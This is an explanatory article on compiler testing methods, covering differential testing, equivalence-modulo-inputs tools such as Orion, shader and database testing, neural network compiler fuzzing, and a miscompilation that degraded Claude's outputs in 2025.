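Once a test is short enough, a person can work out the answer and act as the oracle instead of trusting the majority. Here, b is 3,419. The comparison `0 != 5` is true, so its value is 1, and `~1` is −2. Multiplying by b gives −6,838. The symbols `-~` add 1, giving −6,837, and the final addition gives 2,147,476,810. The program that GCC produced printed −2,147,483,648 instead.

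Livinskii and colleagues built YARPGen, a generator that could calculate the correct output of its own programs. They used differential testing anyway, because the correct output changes whenever the reducer changes the program, and comparing compilers avoids recalculating it each time.

The same bug also keeps turning up until someone fixes it. Livinskii and colleagues observed that one bug might affect 1% of test programs and another only 0.0001%, so the common one can hide the rare one. They grouped miscompilations by which optimization, when switched off, made the error disappear. This gives a clue to the cause, but switching off the same optimization can make errors from two different bugs disappear.

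### Why a generator stops finding bugs

Csmith triggered fewer compiler errors as developers fixed the bugs it found. In tests on a million random programs, LLVM's miscompilation rate fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. GCC's fell from 0.043% in version 4.1 to 0.005% in version 4.5. These figures probably overstate the general improvement, because the test programs came from the same generator that had exposed many of the bugs.

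Other methods still found many bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had almost stopped finding them. Some of those methods [compare equivalent versions of a program on a single compiler](#one-compiler-checked-on-equivalent-programs). Livinskii and colleagues conclude that a generator stops finding bugs because of its own biases, not because the compiler has no bugs left.

Csmith wraps arithmetic in safety checks, which created one of its biases because the checks can hide the simple patterns that optimizers look for. YARPGen avoids the wrappers by writing programs without loops and tracking every variable's exact value. If a + b would overflow, it writes a − b instead, which is safe because a and b must then have the same sign.

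Another bias is that programs made from many independent random choices tend to look alike, so YARPGen varies the probabilities from one program to the next. One program may use the small integer type `char` for 85% of its variables, and another only 3%. YARPGen also limits some regions of code to certain operators and reuses earlier expressions, which gives the optimizer more opportunities to simplify the code.

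Over two years, YARPGen found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler. There is weaker evidence that the varied probabilities and other deliberate patterns helped. Livinskii and colleagues tried to trigger 22 known LLVM crashes again, with and without these features, and reproduced nine within three days. Four of the nine appeared only with the features and none only without them, but two of those four appeared just once. YARPGen is also limited in what it can test, since its programs contain no function calls and its support for loops is only experimental.

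### Language models as test generators

Language models can write C with far more variety than a fixed grammar can, but early attempts to use them found few serious compiler bugs. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, attribute this to programs that were too short and often invalid. Only 37% of the C programs from one tool, Fuzz4All, were valid, and they averaged 18 lines. An invalid program can still crash a compiler, but it can't reveal a miscompilation because it has no correct output. The models were also slow. Fuzz4All produced about 16,000 valid programs a day, while Csmith can produce about a million overnight.

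Ni and Li's tool, LegoFuzz, uses a language model only for preparation. GPT-4o-mini rewrote functions from 146 open-source projects as small, self-contained ones. LegoFuzz ran each function on varied inputs and recorded which inputs caused no undefined behaviour. This produced 553,246 usable functions for $394. An ordinary program then combined them by inserting calls from one function to another and making them share variables. It took about 0.02 seconds to generate each test program, and some were tens of thousands of lines long.

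LegoFuzz led to 66 bug reports for GCC and LLVM, including 30 miscompilations. Eight of the reports were duplicates, and developers had fixed 56 of the bugs by the time of publication. One GCC miscompilation came from code written in 2006 or earlier, so it had gone undetected in earlier testing. When Ni and Li tested the model's functions separately, they found no bugs, which supports the idea that compiler bugs often depend on combinations of features.

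In *GapForge*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared nine generators on recent versions of GCC and LLVM. They gave each generator 24 hours and counted the crashes and the differences in output between optimization levels.

| Generator | How it makes test programs | GCC failures | LLVM failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | Random choices from a grammar | 0 | 0 |
| DST | Csmith with adjusted probabilities | 0 | 0 |
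| GrayC | Changes to existing programs | 1 | 2 |
| Creal | Functions from real projects inserted into other programs | 2 | 4 |
| Optimuzz | Changes to code in LLVM's internal format | not tested | 6 |
| Fuzz4All | A language model writes each program | 1 | 1 |
| WhiteFox | A language model also uses the compiler's source code | 1 | 3 |
| GapForge | A language model targets lines that earlier tests didn't reach | 5 | 7 |
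| LegoFuzz | An ordinary program combines functions from a language model | 6 | 9 |

Csmith generated more programs than any other tool but found no failures. *FunFuzz* (2026) also reports that Csmith struggles to find new defects in the latest compilers. Using a language model was not enough by itself, since Creal found more failures without one than Fuzz4All or WhiteFox found with one. GapForge exercised more of both compilers' code than LegoFuzz but found fewer failures, so coverage is only a rough guide to how well a generator finds bugs.

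The counts are small, and comparing optimization levels would miss a bug like Ubuntu's that affects every level. The models were also old by 2026 (GapForge used GPT-4o and StarCoder), so the results are weak evidence of what current models could find. These tools still rely on differential testing to find miscompilations. The model supplies all or part of the test program, and the comparison reveals the error.

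### A compiler written by Claude agents

In early 2026, 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, for just under $20,000. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how GCC served as the comparison when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. At first, all the agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

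Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the test cleared the selected files. If it failed, recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed down the cause. The agents could then work on different bugs in parallel. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

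Unlike Csmith's users, Carlini treated GCC as a trusted reference. This was reasonable for testing a new compiler with many bugs, but a kernel that starts and runs may still contain miscompiled code that the test never reaches. The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and could build Linux for three types of processor, although it relied on GCC for one part of the x86 startup code.

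The agents had no internet access, but their compiler was still not independent of existing ones. A review published by Modular, an AI software company, found detailed knowledge of GCC and LLVM in the compiler's design documents. A compiler modelled on GCC may be more likely to repeat GCC's mistakes, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between compilers with unrelated designs.

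## One compiler checked on equivalent programs

Differential testing requires a second compiler, but a tester with only one can compile two programs that should print the same output and compare what they print. If the outputs differ, the compiler has mistranslated at least one of the programs. This is metamorphic testing, with one program as the source input and the other as the follow-up input.

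It is hard to find programs that look different to the compiler but are certain to behave alike, because proving that two programs agree on every possible input is usually impractical. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) avoids this problem by requiring the programs to agree only on the inputs the tester will run.

### Changing code that never runs

Programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if

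P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

Two programs P and Q are equivalent on a set of inputs I if they give the same output on every i in I. They may behave differently on any other input. A compiler C translates P into machine code C(P) and Q into C(Q). If C is correct, C(P) and C(Q) must also give the same output on every i in I.

It is easy to make such programs because a run rarely uses all of a program's code. Take this function:

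```c
int ticket_price(int age) {
    if (age > 65)
        return 5;
    return 8;
}
```

If the only test input is an age of 30, the line `return 5;` never runs. A tester can delete or replace it, and the function will still return 8. But the compiler must produce code that works for every age, so it has to analyse the changed line too. The change may lead it to optimize the surrounding code differently, including the code that does run.

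Le and colleagues built a tool called Orion on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Orion compiles the original program without optimization, runs it on the test inputs, and records the output and which lines ran.
2. It deletes some of the statements that didn't run, chosen at random, to make a variant.
3. It compiles the variant at each of the compiler's five standard optimization levels.
4. It runs the results on the same inputs and compares their output with the recorded output. Any difference indicates a miscompilation.

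Orion usually made about eight variants of each program. Deleting code that never runs can't introduce undefined behaviour into the test, so one valid program yields many valid variants. Orion therefore needed only about 1,500 lines of code, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 for Csmith.

### Two optimizations that clashed in Clang

One of Orion's early finds, LLVM bug 14972, started from a small program in GCC's test suite. The program fills in three structures, each with three one-byte fields, and passes them to a function. The function makes ten checks and calls `abort`, which stops the program, if any value is wrong. All the values are right, so none of the `abort` calls runs. Every compiler Le and colleagues tried handled this program correctly.

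Orion deleted five of the ten `abort` calls. The variant should still have finished normally, but it aborted when Clang, LLVM's C compiler, compiled it with optimization for 32-bit processors. LLVM's developers traced the failure to a chain of events:

1. The function was now short enough for Clang to inline it, which means copying its body into the place where the program calls it.
2. One optimization then combined the separate one-byte fields into a single four-byte read.
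3. Another optimization noticed that a four-byte read goes past the end of a three-byte structure. It treated the read as undefined behaviour and left out the instructions that fill in the structure.

Clang itself introduced a read past the end of the structure, then treated it as the programmer's error. The developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning". Telling Clang to inline the function in the original program also triggers the failure, so the bug could have affected ordinary code.

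GCC made a similar mistake on a variant of a Csmith program. The variant calculated 2,147,483,647 − b inside an inner loop that never ran. GCC moved the calculation into an outer loop that did run, where b eventually reached −1 and the subtraction overflowed. GCC treated the overflow as undefined behaviour in the source program and produced code that ran forever. It had not moved the calculation in the original program because other statements in the inner loop changed b.

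Neither test needed a second compiler, because the original program's output served as the expected output. In both cases, the deleted code affected the result only by changing what the optimizer did, which is why the method is so good at finding optimizer faults.

### Inserting code and changing code that runs

Deletion is limited by how much unused code a program contains. A compiler may also recognise that code as unreachable and remove it, so changing it achieves nothing. If the compiler mistranslates the unused code, the error will go unnoticed because the code never runs.

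Orion's successor, Athena, also inserts statements into the unused code. *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation* (Le, Sun and Su, 2015) describes how Athena takes statements from elsewhere in the program and renames their variables to fit. In one test, Athena inserted a statement that copied from position −1 of an array. The statement never ran, but LLVM crashed while compiling it because part of the optimizer assumed that positions are never negative.

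Athena makes a series of changes and favours variants that differ more from the original program. It divides each program into blocks of statements that contain no branches, and calculates the difference between two sets of blocks A and B as

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

For example, if the original has 10 blocks and a variant keeps 8 of them and adds 4 new ones, the difference is 1 − 8/14, or 0.43. Athena does the same for the links between blocks, averages the two figures, and subtracts a penalty for a change in program size to get the variant's score. If a new variant scores higher than the current one, Athena continues from it. If it scores lower by g, Athena accepts it with probability e^(−σg), where σ is a constant, so small drops in score are more likely to be accepted than large ones.

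A third tool, Hermes, changes code that does run. Sun, Le and Su (2016), in *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*, explain that it records the values each variable takes at selected points in the program. It uses these values to write conditions that are certain to be true or false during the test. It can then do three things:

- add a block of code under a condition that is always false
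- put an existing statement under a condition that is always true
- add a block that runs, changes some variables and then restores them.

One block that Hermes added to a program was this:

```c
if (a < 0)
    for (d = 0; d < 2; d++)
        if (f[c])
            break;
```

At that point, `a` was always 0, so the block never ran. The block contained a read of `f[c]`, which was out of bounds because `c` was 65,535 and the array `f` had only two entries. GCC wrongly assumed that the read was harmless and moved it outside the `if`, so the compiled program crashed.

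The record of the three tools on GCC and LLVM is as follows:

| Tool | Testing period | Reports | Confirmed bugs | Fixed by publication | Confirmed miscompilations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Eleven months to March 2014 | 195 | 147 | 110 | 95 |
| Athena | January 2014 to August 2015 | 83 | 72 | 68 | 28 |
| Hermes | May 2015 to March 2016 | 217 | 168 | 132 | 76 |

The most impressive part of this record is the 95 miscompilations Orion found, 46 of them in GCC. Csmith had taken several years to find around 40 in GCC. Some of the bugs Orion found also affected real programs. After Orion's developers reported one miscompilation in GCC, other people found that the same fault affected the movie player MPlayer.

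The table doesn't show which tool is best, because the later tools tested compilers that the earlier ones had helped to debug. Two direct comparisons favour the newer tool, but both started from bugs that it had already found, which gave it an advantage. Le, Sun and Su ran Orion and Athena for a week on the programs behind 15 of the bugs Athena had found. Athena found 11 of them again and Orion found 2. In the other comparison, Athena found only 3 of 28 bugs that Hermes had discovered, even with far more variants per program.

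Where Hermes puts the new code seems to matter more than whether the code runs. Blocks under an always-false condition alone were enough to trigger 15 of the 28 bugs. These blocks never run, but the code around them does, so the compiler can't easily discard them.

Le, Afshari and Su had hoped to start from real software, so that the tests would resemble code that people write, but 191 of Orion's 195 reports came from Csmith programs, three from compiler test suites, and one from an open-source project. Orion found many inconsistencies in open-source projects, but its developers could reduce only one to a program short enough to report.

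Su's slides for a later talk, *EMI Testing*, give a running total of 1,141 reports and 636 fixes for GCC and LLVM. The report count overstates the number of separate bugs. About a quarter of Orion's reports were duplicates or unconfirmed when its developers published their results.

### Three methods compared on the same compilers

The tools' own results don't show whether testing with equivalent programs finds more bugs than differential testing. In *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2016) compared three methods on GCC 4.4.3 and LLVM 2.6, starting from the same sequence of Csmith programs. The first was differential testing, using Intel's compiler to determine which output was right when GCC and LLVM differed. The second compared the output of one compiler at different optimization levels. The third was equivalence modulo inputs, with eight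 variants of each program. Each method ran for 90 hours on each compiler.

Chen and colleagues counted bugs rather than failing test programs, because one GCC bug made 877 programs fail and another made only one fail. For each failure, they searched the compiler's later versions for the change that made it disappear. They counted failures that disappeared with the same change as one bug.

| | Differential testing | Comparing optimization levels | Equivalence modulo inputs |
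|---|---|---|---|
| Compilations per original program | 11 | 5 | 45 |
| Original programs tried on GCC | 27,990 | 62,552 | 4,794 |
| Bugs found in GCC | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Bugs found in LLVM | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| Total bugs | 26 | 31 | 16 |
| Bugs that only this method found | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Comparing optimization levels found the most bugs, largely because it takes so little computation. It is best at finding optimizer faults. The five bugs that only differential testing found gave the same wrong output at every optimization level. Equivalence modulo inputs found only optimizer faults, including five that the other methods missed because they did not include the program variants. The overlaps imply 41 different bugs in all, ten of which were missed by comparing optimization levels.

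In another test, Chen and colleagues gave all three checks the same programs, including the variants. Differential testing found 34 bugs, comparing optimization levels found 28, and comparing variants with their originals found 16. The last check found nothing that the others missed. In this experiment, the variants were useful as extra test programs, but the other two checks were better ways to check the output.

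This result may be unfair to Orion. Its code wasn't available, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version, which seems to have compared each variant with the original at the same optimization level. Orion compares every variant with the unoptimized original, which should also catch most of the faults that show up as a difference between levels. If their version had done the same, the gap between 16 and 28 would be hard to explain.

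The age of the compilers also matters. Random programs could expose many bugs in GCC 4.4.3 and LLVM 2.6. By 2016, Sun and colleagues rarely found a bug with an unmodified Csmith program, but variants of those programs still exposed about ten bugs a month. Equivalent variants are probably most valuable once the original test programs no longer expose bugs.

Chen and colleagues recommend using all three methods, starting with optimization levels, then differential testing, then equivalence modulo inputs.

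### Doing the optimizer's work by hand

A more recent approach is to apply an optimization to the source code before compiling it. For example, if a loop runs six times, a tester can write its body out twice and run the new loop three times. This change is called loop unrolling, and compilers also make it themselves to speed up programs. The program should give the same output whether the tester or the compiler unrolls the loop.

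Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations*, automated this for four loop optimizations. Their tool adds suitable code to a Csmith program, such as a calculation that gives the same result on every pass through a loop. It then makes a second version with the calculation moved outside the loop and compares the two versions' output. Unlike Orion's variants, these versions don't rely on some of the code going unused.

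In a preliminary test, the tool found three bugs in GCC and two in LLVM, and developers confirmed all five. So the approach can work on current compilers, but tools based on differential testing have found far more bugs in the same period.

The two examples that Wu and colleagues publish are also less clear-cut than Orion's. In the GCC example, moving a calculation out of a loop made an integer overflow warning disappear. The calculation multiplies −66,265,337 by 122, which overflows, and C doesn't define the result. The missing warning is a defect in GCC's overflow detection, but it isn't evidence that GCC miscompiled a valid program. The LLVM example depends on a loop that never ends. Since 2011, the C standard has let compilers assume that some such loops finish, so different behaviour in the two versions isn't necessarily a miscompilation.

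### Graphics drivers without a correct picture

Equivalent programs are even more useful where differential testing works badly. A shader is a small program that a graphics processor runs, often once for every pixel, to compute the colour to display. The device's graphics driver contains a compiler that compiles shaders while an application is running. The application's developers therefore can't test every compiler that will compile their shaders, some of which may not exist yet.

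A shader also has no single correct image. The language standard for shaders allows differences in rounding so that manufacturers can make their processors fast. Two correct drivers may therefore draw slightly different images from the same shader. Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers*, avoided comparing drivers by giving one driver several equivalent shaders. Their tool was first called GLFuzz and later GraphicsFuzz.

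Orion's approach requires a record of which lines ran, but graphics processors typically offer no way to make one. GraphicsFuzz instead adds an input with two parts, x and y, and always sets them to 0 and 1 when the shader runs. Because these values aren't available during compilation, the tool can put any code under the condition x > y, and the compiler can't remove it even though it will never run. The tool can also add x to a number or multiply a number by y without changing the result.

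GraphicsFuzz's six kinds of change also include adding code that runs but uses only its own variables, packing several variables into one, and wrapping existing code in a loop that runs once. Such changes need care to preserve the shader's meaning. For example, if the wrapped code contains a `break` statement meant for an outer loop, it will exit the new loop instead.

Even a harmless change can affect rounding, so GraphicsFuzz can't require identical images. It counts how often each pixel value occurs in each image and raises an alarm if the two sets of counts differ by more than a set tolerance. This method allows small variations in colour, but it also ignores position, so a driver that drew the whole picture upside down would pass. It can also raise false alarms about the compiler, because some shaders magnify tiny rounding differences until the images look entirely different.

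After an alarm, the tool removes its changes in batches as long as the images still differ. This leaves a working shader and a small edit that changes the image when it shouldn't. The result is a persuasive bug report because developers can see the fault damage a carefully designed picture.

Donaldson and colleagues tested 17 combinations of processor and driver from all seven major designers, using 30,000 generated shaders. They reported more than 60 bugs, at least one in every combination. Each of the six kinds of change was necessary to expose at least one bug. Some of the bugs were serious security problems. On a Samsung Galaxy S6, a malicious web page could capture the contents of other browser tabs. On a Windows 10 computer with an AMD processor, visiting a web page could crash the whole system. The manufacturers fixed both.

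In several cases, the driver drew the original shader wrongly and some of the variants correctly, so a person still has to look at both images. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a correct variant in place of the original until the manufacturer fixes the driver.

Google bought the company behind GraphicsFuzz in 2018. *Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production* (Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson, 2020) describes the next 18 months of work, which aimed to improve the official test suite for Vulkan, a standard way for applications to use graphics processors. A manufacturer can use the Vulkan name only after its driver passes this suite, and Android devices that support Vulkan must pass it too.

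If GraphicsFuzz found a bug in a driver that had already passed the suite, the suite had missed something, so the team reduced the failing shader to a short test and submitted it. They added 122 tests that had exposed bugs in drivers or related tools, and another 113 for parts of driver code that the suite had never reached. The second group is weaker, because running code doesn't prove that its result is right, and the team found it hard to give these tests a meaningful oracle.

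These numbers are small compared with the more than 550,000 tests already in the suite. But adding a test has a lasting effect that a single bug report doesn't have, because every later driver has to pass it.

### Splitting a database query into three

Le, Afshari and Su listed database engines among the systems that might benefit from their idea. A database engine resembles a compiler in that it takes a query, usually in SQL, and looks for a fast way to run it. A mistake may silently leave a row out of the answer, and a user with millions of rows is unlikely to notice.

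Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su, one of Orion's developers, found a simple relation for this problem. In SQL, a condition can be true, false or null, which means unknown. For example, "age > 65" is null for a customer whose age is missing. Every row must fall into exactly one of these groups, so for any condition p,

all rows = rows where p + rows where NOT p + rows where p IS NULL.

Suppose a table contains Ana, who is 70, Ben, who is 30, and Cleo, whose age is missing. With the condition "age > 65", the three queries on the right should return Ana, Ben and Cleo respectively. If an engine wrongly treats an unknown age as 0, "NOT (age > 65)" may return both Ben and Cleo. If the last query also returns Cleo, the combined answer has four rows instead of three, a violation the tester can detect without knowing anyone's age.

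The relation misses faults that only move a row from one group to another. If the engine evaluated "age > 65" as "age ≥ 65", a customer aged exactly 65 would appear in the first answer instead of the second, but the combined answer would still be complete.

Rigger and Su built the relation into SQLancer, an open-source tool that creates random tables and queries. In *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2020), they reported 175 bugs in widely used database engines, including MySQL, SQLite, CockroachDB and TiDB. Of these, 77 were logic bugs, where the engine gave a wrong answer, and the rest were crashes and unexpected errors. The engines' developers fixed 125 of the 175 bugs.

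SQLancer has another check that works more like comparing a compiler's optimization levels. An engine can often speed up a search for the rows where p is true, for instance by using an index to skip most of the table. SQLancer rewrites the search so that the engine has to evaluate p for every row, then counts how often it is true. That count must match the number of rows the original search returned. The check can catch a row that has moved from one group to another, as long as the fault affects only the fast version. An engine that evaluated "greater than" incorrectly in the same way in both versions would still pass. Rigger and Su found 159 bugs with this check in a separate testing campaign, 51 of them optimization bugs.

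## Deep learning frameworks compared across implementations

A trained neural network is a series of operations arranged in layers, together with its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A deep learning framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, carries out those operations, often using a compiler that rewrites the network to run faster on a particular chip. Companies that offer language models to the public use inference engines, which do the same job for large numbers of requests.

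A network can give a wrong answer because it learned the wrong thing or because the framework calculated wrongly. Bjarke Roune, a former software lead for Google's TPU chips, calls the first "wrong AI" and the second "buggy AI". Differential testing can find framework errors because the same network with the same weights should give nearly the same output on every correct framework.

Suppose a network for reading handwritten digits mistakes a certain 1 for a 7. A framework that runs this network correctly must output 7. If it outputs 9 or 1, the framework has a fault, although a tester who checked only the label would count the 1 as a success.

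### One trained network on three back ends

In *CRADLE*, Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019) tested Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. Keras could pass its calculations to any of three libraries, called back ends: TensorFlow, Theano and Microsoft's CNTK. They collected 30 trained networks and ran each on several back ends with the same inputs, using 15 versions of Keras. They did not test training because it usually involves random choices, so two correct runs can produce different networks.

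Even correct back ends rarely agree exactly. Theano and CNTK always differed slightly, by amounts from 10⁻⁵ down to less than 10⁻¹⁰. Pham and colleagues therefore measured whether a difference affected the answer. For networks that classify images, they gave each back end a score of

2^(5 − r),

where r is the rank of the correct label in its output, or a score of 0 if the label was not in the top five. The distance between two back ends is the difference between their scores. In one case, TensorFlow correctly ranked "petri dish" first and scored 16. CNTK's first choice was "analog clock", and it scored 0 because "petri dish" wasn't in its top five. The distance was 16, the maximum.

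The fault was in batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through a network. It should divide by √(v + ε), where v is the variance of those numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The Keras code for CNTK divided by √v + ε instead. If ε is 0.001 and v is 1, the two divisors are 1.0005 and 1.001, so the mistake hardly matters. If v is 0.0001, they are 0.033 and 0.011, and the faulty code returns numbers about three times too large. For the network that misclassified the petri dish, the two back ends classified 580 of 5,000 images inconsistently.

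Measuring accuracy would not always have revealed this bug. It also affected a network that identifies dog breeds, yet that network put the right label first on 29.9% of images with both back ends, evidently because the bug corrected as many answers as it made wrong. The distance that Pham and colleagues used can also miss differences. If neither back end has the correct label in its top five, the distance is 0 however much their outputs differ.

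CRADLE found 12 bugs, of which seven produced wrong outputs and five caused crashes. Developers had fixed nine by publication. These counts overstate CRADLE's record because some of the tests ran on old versions of Keras, with bugs that developers had already fixed in newer ones. Only three of the bugs were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed two of those. Still, the tests supplied with Keras detected none of the 12.

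### How rounding differences grow through the layers

When two back ends produce different results, a tester has to find where the difference began. It often began before the layer with the largest difference, because each layer works on the previous layer's output and can magnify any difference already there.

Suppose that each layer doubles the existing difference and adds 0.0000001 of new rounding error. In a second version of the network, a fault in layer 4 adds another 0.001. Pham and colleagues calculate how sharply the difference grows at each layer as

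R = (d − p) / (p + 10⁻⁷),

where d is the average difference after the layer and p is the difference before it. The small constant prevents division by zero.

| Layer | Difference from rounding alone | R | Difference with a fault in layer 4 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.0000001 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0000003 | 1 | 0.0000003 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0000007 | 1 | 0.0000007 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0000015 | 1 | 0.0010015 | 1,251 |
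| 5 | 0.0000031 | 1 | 0.0020031 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.0000063 | 1 | 0.0040063 | 1 |

With the fault, the difference is largest at layer 6, but R jumps at layer 4. A fixed tolerance on the final output would be less reliable. In a fault-free network with 16 such layers, rounding alone would cause a difference of 0.0066, which is more than the fault causes here.

Real layers are less regular than this, and some shrink differences. The method still worked well on the seven bugs that produced wrong outputs. For four of them, the first function it highlighted was the one developers fixed. That saves a lot of work, since the run that exposed the batch normalization bug called back-end functions 781 times.

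### Random networks that avoid undefined numbers

Existing trained networks tend to use familiar combinations of operations. *NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) generates random networks to reach more of a compiler's code, much as Csmith generates random C programs.

Most random combinations of operations are invalid. For example, two matrices can be multiplied only if the first has as many columns as the second has rows. NNSmith adds one operation at a time and uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of conditions, to check that the sizes fit. The solver tends to return the smallest size allowed, often 1, so the tests would vary little. NNSmith therefore also requires many of the sizes to fall in randomly chosen ranges, such as 4 to 7 or 8 to 15.

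A valid network can still produce infinity or an undefined result, for instance by taking the square root of a negative number. With random inputs and weights, this happened in 56.8% of networks with 20 operations. Correct compilers may handle such values differently, which causes false alarms. Infinities can also hide faults. If one compiler calculates 50 where another calculates 60, and the next operation raises both to a large enough power, both outputs become infinity, so they match.

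NNSmith searches for inputs and weights that avoid the problem. It finds the first operation that fails, measures how far that operation's input is outside the permitted range, and adjusts the network's inputs and weights to reduce the gap. Suppose a network calculates √(x − 5) and the search starts at x = 3, so the number under the root is −2 and the gap is 2. After four steps of 0.5, x reaches 5 and the root is defined. On networks with 10 operations, this kind of search succeeded 98% of the time and took 3.5 milliseconds on average.

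NNSmith then compares the compiled network's output with PyTorch's. If the outputs differ, it can recompile the network with optimization turned off. If that changes the compiled network's output, the bug is probably in the optimizer.

In seven months, NNSmith found 72 new bugs in four systems, 40 of them in the open-source compiler TVM. Developers confirmed 58 and fixed 51. Most of the bugs, 55 of the 72, caused crashes or error messages, so the comparison was essential only for the other 17. In one of those, TVM rewrote

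(⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ × i) mod z as (x mod y) mod z.

With x = 7, y = 10, i = 2 and z = 5, the original gives 1 and the rewritten version gives 2.

Some networks turn a harmless rounding difference into a large difference in output. The sigmoid function, for example, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a large input, one compiler may return 0.9999999 and another may round it to 1. If the next operation rounds down to a whole number, the outputs become 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues treat such mismatches as false alarms and reduce them by setting a generous tolerance and filtering out known patterns.

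Researchers disagree about which differences count as errors. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026), which presents a tool called Reprise, classes a similar case as a wrong result. The network calculates a set of probabilities, adds them up and rounds the total down. PyTorch's compiler replaces the total with exactly 1, which is mathematically correct. But each probability is stored with a small rounding error, so the calculated total can be slightly less than 1, which rounds down to 0. The compiler is wrong only if it should reproduce the original program's rounding errors rather than the exact mathematics.

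### Wrong outputs that current tools miss

Silent errors remain common in these compilers. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of high-priority PyTorch bug reports, up to April 2025. In 19.2% of them, the compiler had produced a wrong output without warning, which made such errors almost as common as crashes. One of these bugs prevented the language model OLMo from training properly.

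Li and colleagues then ran five testing tools on versions of PyTorch that contained 77 known bugs of this kind. Together the tools found 26, and NNSmith found only four. The tools found none of the 15 bugs in the part of the compiler that works out what the user's program does, mainly because they rarely generated code that triggers them. But for four of the 15, the usual comparison of one compiled run with one uncompiled run was also inadequate. A tester could detect one bug only by running the compiled model several times on different inputs and noticing that the outputs were suspiciously consistent.

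Compilers also save code from earlier runs and may reuse it when they shouldn't. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a PyTorch bug involving two similar functions, one for addition and one for multiplication. The program first adds 6 and 3 and gets 9. It then multiplies 6 by 3 and gets 9 again, because the compiler has reused the code for addition. Each calculation gives the right answer when run by itself.

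The tool Rondo looks for compiler bugs by comparing three results for the same input: one without compilation, one from a freshly reset compiler, and one from a compiler that has already handled other runs. If only the last is wrong, the fault depends on something the compiler saved. Rondo also checks gradients, the numbers that training uses to adjust the weights. In one known bug, the output was correct but the gradients were missing, so the affected weights might never have improved.

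The table gives the results for NNSmith and three tools from 2026. Li and colleagues' AlignGuard uses a language model to alter existing tests so that they resemble known bugs.

| Tool | Bugs found | Confirmed by developers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSmith | 72 | 58 | 51 |
| AlignGuard | 23 | 23 | 10 |
| Reprise | 25 | 19 | 7 |
| Rondo | 117, of which 39 reported | 35 | 18 |

The tools looked for different kinds of bugs, so their totals are not a fair ranking. All 23 bugs that AlignGuard found were silent errors, compared with 10 of the 25 that Reprise found.

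Testers can also run the same library on two kinds of hardware. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) compared results from CPUs and GPUs, and also looked for crashes. It reported 26 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, and developers had confirmed 18 of them. They rejected one report because they considered the difference normal for two numerical libraries.

Metamorphic testing works here too. Roune wrote a program that took existing compiler tests and made them more complicated in ways that didn't change the result, so one test could become 20. The program found many bugs, and Roune recommends the approach for any AI compiler.

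### The compiler bug that degraded Claude

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's language model Claude received worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests to the wrong servers and, at its peak, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third was a miscompilation by XLA:TPU, which compiles networks for Google's TPU chips.

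Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program then chooses among the likely ones. To find these quickly, Anthropic used an approximate version of "top-k", an operation that returns the k most probable tokens. The approximation was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the compiled operation could drop the most probable token.

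An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, partly because the model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format while the compiler converted some later operations to 32 bits. In the 16-bit format, 0.4003 and 0.4007 both round to about 0.4004, so two tokens may be tied in one operation but not in another. In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the sampling program and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed the separate fault in top-k.

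Anthropic learned of the problem from user complaints rather than from a planned comparison. According to its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed reports from users helped its engineers identify and isolate the bugs. The top-k bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Comparing approximate with exact top-k could have exposed the bug before release, because both must include the most probable token when given the same probabilities. Theorem Labs, a software verification company, argues that tests generated from the definition of top-k alone would have caught it. This is easier to say in hindsight, since the tests would also have had to include the configurations that triggered the bug. Roune attributes the bug to insufficient testing of an operation that was new to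 the compiler.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip. To check that they agree, testers would do better to compare token probabilities or top-k lists than replies. Replies are a less direct test because sampling involves chance, so two correct systems can answer the same prompt differently.

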